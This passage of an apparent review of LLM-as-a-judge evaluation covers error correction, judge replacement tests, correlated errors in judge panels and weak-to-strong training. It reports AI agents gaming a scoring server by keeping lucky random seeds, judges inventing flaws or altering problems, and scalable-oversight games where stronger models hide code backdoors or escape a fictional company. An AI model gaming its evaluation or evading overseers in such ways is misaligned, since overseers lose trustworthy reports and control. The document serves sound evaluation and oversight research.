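One way to save money on expert grades is to measure the judge's error rates once and apply them to every later candidate. A correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 does this by estimating the candidate's score as (a + q − 1) / (p + q − 1). For the first judge in the table, that gives (0.915 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.9, which is correct. But the denominator is only 0.35, so dividing by it almost triples any error in a. Chen and colleagues prove that with large samples this correction is always noisier than prediction-powered inference.

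Reuse also assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes about every candidate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions, where Gemma 3 12B's true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. Mistral Large, the judge, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both scores with error rates measured on only one of the models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. PPI++, which used separate expert grades for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead. The judge was barely better than chance at grading Gemma's answers, and in such cases Fiedler advises making a weaker claim whichever correction is used.

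Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found the same problem when comparing versions of coding agents, with software tests as the ground truth. Across 20 pairs of configurations, estimates of the difference from the judges' raw verdicts were off by 3.8 points. Correcting the new version's score with error rates from the old one raised the error to 19.5 points.

Grading both versions afresh solves this, but the judge then helps even less than it does with a single score. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, which leaves few differences for the judge to detect. Under simplifying assumptions, Li shows that the gain from using the judge shrinks by a factor of (1 − r) / (1 − r′), where r is the correlation between the two versions' results and r′ is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. If r is 0.6 and the errors are uncorrelated, a judge that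 adds 50% to the value of expert grades when scoring one version adds only 20% when comparing two. With 80 labelled tasks, Li found that the judge narrowed the confidence interval by 5%, about as much as labelling 9 more tasks would.

### Testing whether a model can replace a grader

Some developers want to stop paying for expert grades altogether once they trust the judge. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for when this is justified. At least three people grade the same 50 to 100 items. The developer sets one person aside and checks, for each item, whether that person or the model agrees better with the remaining graders, counting a tie as a win for both. The model beats that person if its share of wins is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance. The developer repeats this for each person, and the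 model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance reflects the money saved, so Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. A model can therefore "beat" an expert while matching the rest of the panel somewhat less often than the expert does. That trade-off may be sensible for routine work, but it makes the test most lenient in the fields where people tend to hire experts.

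Even so, many models failed. Calderon and colleagues tried six on ten datasets, and with plain instructions none passed on MT-Bench or on a well-known set of graded summaries. Two models passed on the summaries when the prompt included four worked examples. Results also varied within a task. Every model tested on photographs of skin lesions passed on questions about colour, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

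A judge can help experts without being fit to replace them. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts could nearly double the value of expert grades for some candidates, but GPT-4o, a later model, failed the replacement test.

The original test requires the same people to grade every item, which rarely happens in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human grades for each item, replaces one with the model's grade, and measures how much agreement among the three changes. The model passes if the swap increases disagreement by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. The test often needs only about 100 items.

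Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 datasets, using only the models suited to each kind of material. The models passed in 71 of the 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. The pass rate rose to 47% when each model used its best prompt, although trying up to five prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. Four datasets, including one about persuasiveness and one about hate speech, had no passing model.

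One dataset of images came with correct labels, so the team could check the test against them. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works where people are mostly right, as they were on 94% of these images.

The test is less useful when the human graders are unreliable. If they barely agree with each other, even a model that answers at random can pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2 on a scale like kappa's. A bias that the model shares with the graders is harder to guard against, because it makes the model's grades look like those of a panel member. Passing also doesn't show that the judge's average error is zero. A judge could pass and still score one candidate two points too high,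 which is enough to reverse the ranking of two close candidates, and the developer would need new expert grades to find out.

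## What happens when the judge is weaker than the system it scores

Correcting a judge's scores statistically requires experts who can tell how far off the scores are. When the system being scored outperforms the experts as well as the judge, nobody can reliably measure the judge's error, so a developer needs to know what kinds of mistakes to expect.

### Errors the judge would have made itself

Suppose a candidate summarises a drug trial and writes that a p-value of 0.04 means there is a 96% chance that the drug works. This is a common misreading. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if the drug had no effect, not the chance that it works. A judge with the same misconception accepts the sentence, even if it reads more carefully or grades the answer five times. Krumdick and colleagues found this pattern in finance, where judges were usually much worse at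 grading answers to questions they had got wrong themselves.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, describes model judges that graded how well other models assigned diagnosis codes. The judges confused long-standing conditions with newly inferred ones and mishandled conditions from the patient's past, which made the models they graded look more accurate than they were. A judge that performs well on some material can also perform poorly when that material changes. In another study in the review, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.78 when checking medical concepts, but at only 0.24 when the concepts had been deliberately altered.

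### Correct answers that look wrong

Ignorance can also make a judge too harsh. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens a different door with nothing behind it. The contestant may then switch to the remaining door, and switching wins two times out of three. A judge who thinks the two closed doors must have even odds will mark the correct answer wrong.

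Such mistakes become more common as the candidate improves. Suppose a judge answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly and rejects any answer that differs from its own. If its mistakes are independent of the candidate's, the share of its rejections that are unfair is

c(1 − j) / [c(1 − j) + j(1 − c)],

where c is the candidate's accuracy and j is the judge's. For a candidate that gets 60% of the questions right, 27% of the rejections are unfair. For one that gets 95% right, 83% are. This is also how a weak judge can end up ranking a better candidate below a worse one.

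Judges sometimes invent reasons to reject an answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* cites judges that misdescribed an answer or made up a flaw in it. One judge based on GPT-4o was supposed to grade matching tasks in clinical trial design, but it changed the problems to "solve" them.

### Fluency, length and confidence

A judge who can't follow an argument can still see how well it reads. For example, if one legal memo has clear headings and a confident conclusion, and another is hesitant but cites the right precedent, a judge who doesn't know the precedent will probably prefer the first.

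According to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, model judges have rewarded fluent writing despite factual errors, mistaken clear organisation for completeness, and treated an assertive tone as a sign of professional credibility. They may also favour longer answers. On summaries of clinical documents, some judges tracked the experts' scores less closely than BERTScore, an older automatic measure that compares a text's wording with a reference and does not assess its medical content.

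Presentation matters less when a judge has something definite to check. Across 13 studies in the review, agreement between model judges and experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Agreement was 89% when judges checked individual statements in hospital summaries against the patient's record, and 73% when they rated mental-health counselling. The choice of comparison can also make a judge look better than it is. One judge matched at least one of the experts 83% of the time, but matched the majority only 51% of the time.

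The review groups its results by task rather than by how the judge's capability compared with the candidate's, so we can't tell from it how much of this variation comes from a capability gap. Some of the variation surely comes from the experts, who also disagree more about counselling than about facts.

### What an answer leaves out

A judge can check each statement in an answer, but it has nothing to check when a statement is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects AI tools that listen to medical consultations and draft the clinical notes. In three published audits of such notes, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors.

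The team built 500 pairs of notes, each with one complete note and one containing a single planted error. The error was an omission, such as a missing drug allergy, in 298 pairs and an added or altered statement in the other 202. Eight versions of a model judge graded nearly all the notes against the transcripts. The versions differed in whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it graded once or eight times.

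Fox and colleagues measured how often each judge scored the flawed note below the complete one, counting ties as half, so that guessing would give 0.5. The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered statements, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. A clinic would have no complete version to compare a note with. Under those conditions, the judge that did best on omissions flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

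The usual remedies of telling the judge to look for omissions, asking it eight times, and letting a program rewrite the prompt mostly changed how many notes it flagged and did little to help it tell good notes from bad. The researchers suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to look for. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both still missed most omissions, and neither could reliably detect one when the note mentioned the same fact elsewhere.

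The eight judges ran without extended reasoning, which probably made the results worse. The better of the two listing methods used a prompt that had been almost useless until the team let the model reason. But a Gemini judge also did worse on omissions than on other errors, scoring no more than 0.68 on omissions and at least 0.95 on added or altered statements. People may not share this weakness. In a separate study of AI-drafted messages to patients, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or not.

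Capable judges also overlook omissions, but the problem is harder to fix when the judge is weak. Fox's listing method works because the transcript contains everything the note should cover. But a judge grading a treatment plan has to work out from its own knowledge what the plan should include. If it has never learned that two drugs interact, it cannot notice that the plan fails to warn about the interaction.

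### Judging newer models' answers

A developer who has trained a judge on one generation of models will want to use it on the next. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well this works on olympiad-style maths problems with known answers. They sorted models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. The strong models were mostly newer.

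The judges saw two answers to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect, and had to pick the correct one. Both answers came from the same model, so the judge could not rely on differences in style between models. It got credit only if it chose correctly in both orders, which means that random guessing would score about 25%. The team trained three judges in three ways: on examples of good verdicts, on pairs of good and bad verdicts, and on both. They defined

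FutureProof = accuracy on strong models' answers − accuracy on weak models' answers

for a judge trained only on weak models' answers. A negative value means that the judge does worse on the stronger models. FutureProof was negative for all nine combinations of judge and training method, with drops of 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that depends more on knowledge, the drops were smaller, at 0.1 to 1.8 points.

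The table gives the maths results for the third training method, along with the scores of the same judges before any training.

| Judge | Untrained, weak models' answers | Untrained, strong models' answers | Trained on weak, weak models' answers | Trained on weak, strong models' answers | Retrained on strong, strong models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 27.8% | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
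| Ministral 8B | 33.8% | 29.1% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 40.8% | 38.0% | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

Retraining judges on strong models' answers raised their accuracy on those answers in all nine combinations, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. In six, the gain was larger than the original drop. Giving an existing judge some extra training on the new answers added 0 to 3.3 points, compared with 4.3 to 7.0 for full retraining by the same method.

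Singh and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between the answers a judge trained on and the ones it later grades. That can't be the whole explanation, because untrained judges also did worse on the strong models' answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. Stronger models' wrong answers may be more convincing. Training can overcome this, since the retrained judges did better on strong models' answers than on weak models' in eight of the nine combinations.

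The study is better evidence about judges going out of date than about judges weaker than the candidate. Llama and Ministral solved only 23% and 26% of the problems themselves, clearly fewer than the strong models, but Mistral solved 42% and belonged to the strong group. Retraining required an answer key to label each pair. A developer can repeat this for every new model in mathematics, but not on tasks where nobody can tell which answer is right. Judges also did up to 10 points worse on problems absent from their training than on new answers to familiar problems.

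### How oversight fails as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the capability gap directly, using four games in which an overseer tries to stop a model that is trying to beat it. They had many models play against each other and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses to compare players. An overseer with rating E_G beats an opponent with rating E_H with probability

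p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer rated equal to the system it scores has a 50% chance of winning. The chance falls to 36% if the overseer is rated 100 points lower, and to 9% if it is rated 400 points lower.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To connect them to general ability, Engels and colleagues used each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They assumed that skill at a game is flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and finally levels off. On the rising part,

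game rating = E₁ + α(g − g₁),

where g is general ability, g₁ is the minimum needed to play, E₁ is the rating at that minimum, and α is how much each extra point of general ability is worth. Overseers and their opponents can have different values of α, so a 400-point gap in general ability may translate into a much larger or smaller gap in the game.

The researchers then calculated how often a weak overseer would succeed with help from a chain of models. The overseer first checks a slightly stronger model, which checks a stronger one, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Three steps that each have an 80% chance of success give an overall chance of 0.8³, or 51%. The table shows the results for a 400-point gap in general ability, using the number of steps that works best.

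| Game | What the stronger model tries to do | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide its identity from a group that is trying to vote it out | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge, against an opponent arguing the other side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a deliberate fault in a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

Success rates generally fall further as the gap grows. The 51.7% for Debate is close to complete failure, even though it is much higher than the other figures, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. In the other games, an overseer playing at random would almost never win.

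Oversight fails for different reasons in different games. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often mainly because more of their sabotaged programs worked. A working backdoor from a stronger model was no more likely to get past the overseer than one from a weaker model. In Debate, the judge's success depended on its own ability and hardly at all on the debaters', at least on the main set of questions. Engels and colleagues conclude that oversight should use tasks that favour the overseer from the start and on which extra ability helps the overseer more than its opponent.

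The percentages are rough because they assume that the straight lines continue beyond the models tested, that neither side's skill levels off, and that success at one step doesn't affect the next. The models were also following instructions to misbehave in simplified games, and all are now old. A candidate that is honestly trying to answer a question should be easier to judge than one trying to fool the judge. The results support the claim that oversight depends heavily on the task more strongly than they support any particular failure rate.

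### Weak supervisors and strong students

The main evidence against this pessimism comes from training. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can end up more accurate than the weaker model. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes it, the experiment has three steps. The researchers train a small model on correct labels to act as the supervisor, then train a large model, the student, on labels that the supervisor has produced. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could have done. The result is the *performance gap recovered*:

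PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 72% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, PGR is (72 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.6. A student that only imitated its supervisor would score 0.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used their smallest model to supervise their largest on a range of language tasks. With ordinary training, the large model recovered a median of about 25% of the gap between its supervisor's performance and its own performance when trained on correct labels. Changing the training objective to let the large model confidently disagree with its supervisor raised this to nearly 80%.

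A student model can outperform its supervisor because it already knows something about the task. Suppose a small model labels maths solutions as right or wrong with 70% accuracy, and its errors are random. A large model trained on those labels can already tell sound arguments from unsound ones, and the sound ones are usually labelled "right". The simplest rule that fits most of the labels is then the correct one, and the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors only by memorising them individually. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) calls this "pseudo-label correction", and adds that the student can extend what it has learned to material that the labels cover poorly.

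The explanation also suggests that the method will fail when the supervisor's errors follow a pattern. If the supervisor consistently accepts long solutions, length predicts its labels, and a capable student can learn to use length too. A weak judge's typical errors are patterned in this way, including shared misconceptions, a preference for fluent prose and a failure to notice omissions. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves a version of this for a simplified setting, in which training on biased weak labels does not lead to the right answer however many labels the developer collects.

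Burns and colleagues' change to the training objective helped little or did harm when the supervisor was nearly as strong as the student. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that the student often ended up worse than its supervisors when the test material differed from the training material. They got better results by combining several supervisors and letting the student learn how much weight to give each one.

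### The newest result

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents look for better ways to train the student. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

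The agents' methods relied heavily on the student's existing knowledge. One method compared the supervisor's labels with the student's predictions before training, estimated where the supervisor was likely to be wrong, and adjusted the labels used to train the student. Such methods work less well when the student's initial predictions are poor. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and coding. Both worked on mathematics, but one failed on coding, where the student's initial predictions were much weaker. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise.

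The agents also had help that a developer facing a truly superhuman model would lack. They never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that used those labels to calculate PGR. Some exploited this by trying many random starting points and keeping the ones that scored well. The PGR of 0.97 shows that weak labels can be enough to train a strong model almost as well as correct ones, but not that a developer could find the right method without correct labels to test it on.

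### Training is not measurement

Weak-to-strong generalisation improves the student but not the judge. The judge still marks the student down wherever the student corrects one of the judge's mistakes, as in the reversed rankings that Dorner and colleagues demonstrated. More successful training therefore leads the judge to underrate the student by a wider margin.

PGR avoids this problem only because researchers choose tasks with known answers and calculate it from the correct labels. On a task where the weak judge is the best one available, a developer cannot calculate PGR, and so cannot tell whether a student has surpassed its supervisor or learned the supervisor's biases.

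The developer could make the student the new judge, since it may well grade more accurately than the old one. But confirming this would again require ground truth, and the mistakes the student inherited would be the hardest to find, because the old judge would make them too.

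## Panels of model judges and the errors they share

A developer who doubts a single model judge can combine the verdicts of several, hoping that most of them will not share any one judge's misconception. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for such panels. Across six datasets, a panel of smaller models from different families (each a developer's line of related models) outperformed a single large judge. The panel was also less biased towards related models and cost less than a seventh as much.

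Like expert panels, panels of models usually combine their verdicts by majority vote or averaging. A developer can instead fail an answer only when every judge objects, to limit false alarms, or when any judge objects, to avoid missing errors.

### What independent votes would add

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³), and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. The majority would be right 94.2% of the time with five such judges and 98.0% with nine.

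Real judges tend to fail on the same questions. If r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

independent ones. Averaging k independent verdicts divides their random variation by k, and averaging correlated verdicts divides it only by this smaller number. Five judges at r = 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5.

| Error correlation | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Unlimited judges |
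|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The effective number describes noise and does not translate directly into accuracy. Suppose five judges are each 80% accurate, all give the same verdict on 60% of questions, and vote independently on the rest. Their errors have a correlation of 0.6, and the majority is right 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 94.2% = 85.7% of the time. The panel is 5.7 points more accurate than a single judge, while a panel of fully independent judges would be 14.2 points more accurate.

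### Asking the same judge again

The cheapest way to get more votes is to run one judge several times. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, ran each of its 21 evaluators several times. Each evaluator is a model with a rubric for one kind of failure, such as unsafe replies or mathematical errors. False alarms had overwhelmed the company's analysts. When a second model re-examined 140,000 reported failures, it could not confirm 94% of them.

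The team ran most evaluators three to five times and flagged an answer only if every run failed it, chose a judge model for each evaluator, and rewrote many rubrics to fail only clear and serious cases. After these changes, flags on 2,482 synthetic test cases fell from 4,002 to 88, while correct flags rose from 24 to 43. The share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The evaluators also caught all 570 severe failures that the team had constructed as a check.

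Repeated runs account for only part of this. For three of the evaluators, going from one run to three with the same rubric reduced flags by about 40% on average. The team's records suggest that the rubric changes were the main cause, and five evaluators still use a single run. The team also tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases, so the evaluators may do worse on new material.

Repeated runs help when a judge's verdict varies from run to run. If a judge wrongly fails a good answer 30% of the time, it will do so three times in a row only 2.7% of the time. But if it misreads the rubric the same way every time, every run will give the same wrong verdict. MagicSchool's evaluator for incomplete answers raised a flag only when five runs were unanimous, and all 20 of its remaining flags were false.

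Requiring unanimity can also hide real failures. A judge that notices a failure 80% of the time will notice it in all three runs only 51% of the time. MagicSchool records split verdicts separately, and Rohlfs and colleagues warn against using the unanimity rule for live moderation. They considered panels of different models but decided that the extra upkeep outweighed the measurable gain.

### Different models, the same mistakes

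Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The ground truth was the majority verdict of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges.

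The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time. A simulation that assumed independent votes and allowed for some items being harder than others predicted about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A developer would need ground truth to identify the best judge. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulation. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

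Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable minority views. But the panel had only 2.0 effective votes on a separate test with fixed correct answers, where its majority was right 92.7% of the time. Kohli also estimates that panels of people have about twice as many effective votes as the model panel. That comparison is biased in people's favor because their majority verdict was the ground truth, so a mistake most of them made would not have counted as an error.

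Adding more models doesn't help much either. Li, Yu and Li (2026) used the same three collections of questions in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* and found that 32 judges were worth between 2.0 and 2.2 effective votes. A panel can still be useful with so few. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt was worth about 2.6 effective votes, yet it outperformed each of its members.

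An average correlation can also understate how often every model fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. Voting cannot produce the correct answer to a problem if none of the models gave it. Errors in the answer key could explain some of these cases, and Chen tested models on solving problems, not on judging solutions.

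### Favouring familiar answers

A panel can also be biased towards particular candidates. A judge with self-preference overrates its own answers, as some models did in Epoch's tests. Family preference extends this to other models from the same family. Judges may also favour any model that makes mistakes similar to their own, whoever built it. Barring models from judging their own answers removes only self-preference.

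Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answer first may be right. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. All eight models showed the bias, and revealing the models' names slightly reduced it.

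The result compares the model's judgment with those of the other seven judges, so it does not prove that the model was wrong about its own answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises the related objection that a judge may accept its own wrong answer because it cannot solve the problem, and might be just as lenient with a similarly wrong answer from another model. Only extra leniency toward its own answer would count as self-preference.

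*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models favor answers from their own family, with no judge grading its own output. When a judge's support for its own family was compared with its support for the others, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi hardly biased, mostly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. When different judges' support for the same family was compared instead, every family got more support from its own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The difference was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi.

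Judges may prefer text from their own model family partly because its wording is familiar. Such text was easier for them to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the measured preference by 61%. The preference may not be universal, since *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges.

### Favouring similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested for the wider preference. They needed a measure of similarity that would not count two models as alike merely because both were usually right. Their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

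CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. On each multiple-choice question, a model assigns a probability to every option. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the products gives the chance that they would pick the same one, and c_obs is the average over all questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. With n options per question,

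c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option.

For example, two models that are each 70% accurate on four-option questions should agree 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 52% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 76% of the time, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / 0.48, or 0.5. A score of 0 means the models agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 is the maximum. Unlike a simple correlation of errors, CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

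*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that the formula assumes wrong answers spread evenly over the options. If one wrong option is especially tempting, unrelated models will often choose it, and CAPA will overstate their similarity.

Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, both with and without the options. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong, without a reference answer.

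Judges gave higher scores to candidates that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation reflected real differences in quality, because weaker candidates also tend to be less similar to a capable judge. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 and statistically significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct and only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Qwen2.5 7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 51%.

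"Preference" may be a misleading word for this, because a judge without a reference will tend to accept mistakes that it would make itself, even if it has no preference for the candidate's style. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they used one model's multiple-choice answers as the answer key for others. This inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same provider, although the procedure did not involve reading their prose.

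Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only a correlation between similarity and higher scores. To show causation, they would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

### Whether errors are still converging

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend. Kim and colleagues found the same in more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. If the trend continues, panel members will become less independent as they improve.

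Tests in 2026 confirm that leading models still share errors, but they do not settle whether the overlap is growing. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same wrong options more often than the options' general appeal would explain, which answers the objection to CAPA.

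Results for particular pairs of models conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most closely correlated judges in Kohli's panel, with a correlation of 0.60. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of a Claude and a Gemini model across 62 tasks, while weaker models shared error patterns. The overlap therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the models, so a developer cannot safely rely on a figure measured elsewhere.

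### Building a better panel

Choosing judges from different developers reduces the overlap in their errors, but often only slightly. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In Kohli's study, the averages were 0.44 and 0.39. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of judges fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

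Lower correlation does not guarantee fewer shared errors either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that two judges both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each judge accepts. If both accept 20% and r is 0.36, they both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Replacing one with a judge from another family might lower r to 0.26 and the shared errors to 8.2%. But if the new judge accepts 25% of false claims, the figure is back up to 9.5%. When Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from the internal activity of 15 models, pairing across families lowered shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method and raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

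Using judges from different developers is still a sensible precaution against favouritism. In Awuni's study, changing which model families were on the panel altered 18.5% of the pairwise results, compared with a balanced panel.

A more direct approach is to test possible judges on questions with known answers and choose those whose errors overlap least. Li and colleagues began with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. Their measure of the panel's effective size rose by 25% to 56%, and accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models they removed were among the six most accurate, so even strong judges can be redundant.

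Kuai and colleagues kept all three of their judges and gave less weight to those whose errors overlapped. This raised accuracy to 88.2%, from 84.7% with a simple majority vote, but weighting the judges by accuracy alone gave 88.1%. The evidence so far supports checking each judge's accuracy first, then adjusting for overlap as a refinement.

Researchers can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give judges a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. Two judges that accept both statements must share an error. The check misses shared errors when both judges accept the false statement and reject the true one.

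People can correct a bias that all the models share. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) averaged the scores of three model judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The averaged scores were consistently stricter than those of medical expert panels, so the researchers calibrated them on 300 of the experts' scores.

Developers often send people only the cases on which the models disagree. In Kohli's test, the judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Even if people had corrected every split verdict, 29 unanimous errors would have remained. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes checking "accept" verdicts against source documents when the risk of a false consensus is high. If there are no sources, experts can grade a random sample of the unanimous verdicts to estimate how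 many are wrong.

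## Training a model on a judge's grades

Any estimate of how often a judge or panel is wrong applies only to the candidate model's current answers. Training the model on the judge's verdicts changes its answers, and so changes how often the judge is wrong.

In each round of training, the model writes several answers to each of many tasks, and the judge gives each answer a score, which serves as the reward. The training program then adjusts the model to make answers that scored above the average for their task more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The adjusted model writes the answers for the next round. If the judge gives a wrong answer a high score, the training program reinforces it just as it would a right one.

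Developers usually test a judge on ordinary answers, but a judge that grades those well can still fail when its grades are used to train a model. Training is in effect a search for whatever the judge scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake. The judge can reward superficial answers, for example, and a model that writes millions of answers will produce some of these by chance.

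### How a rare mistake becomes common

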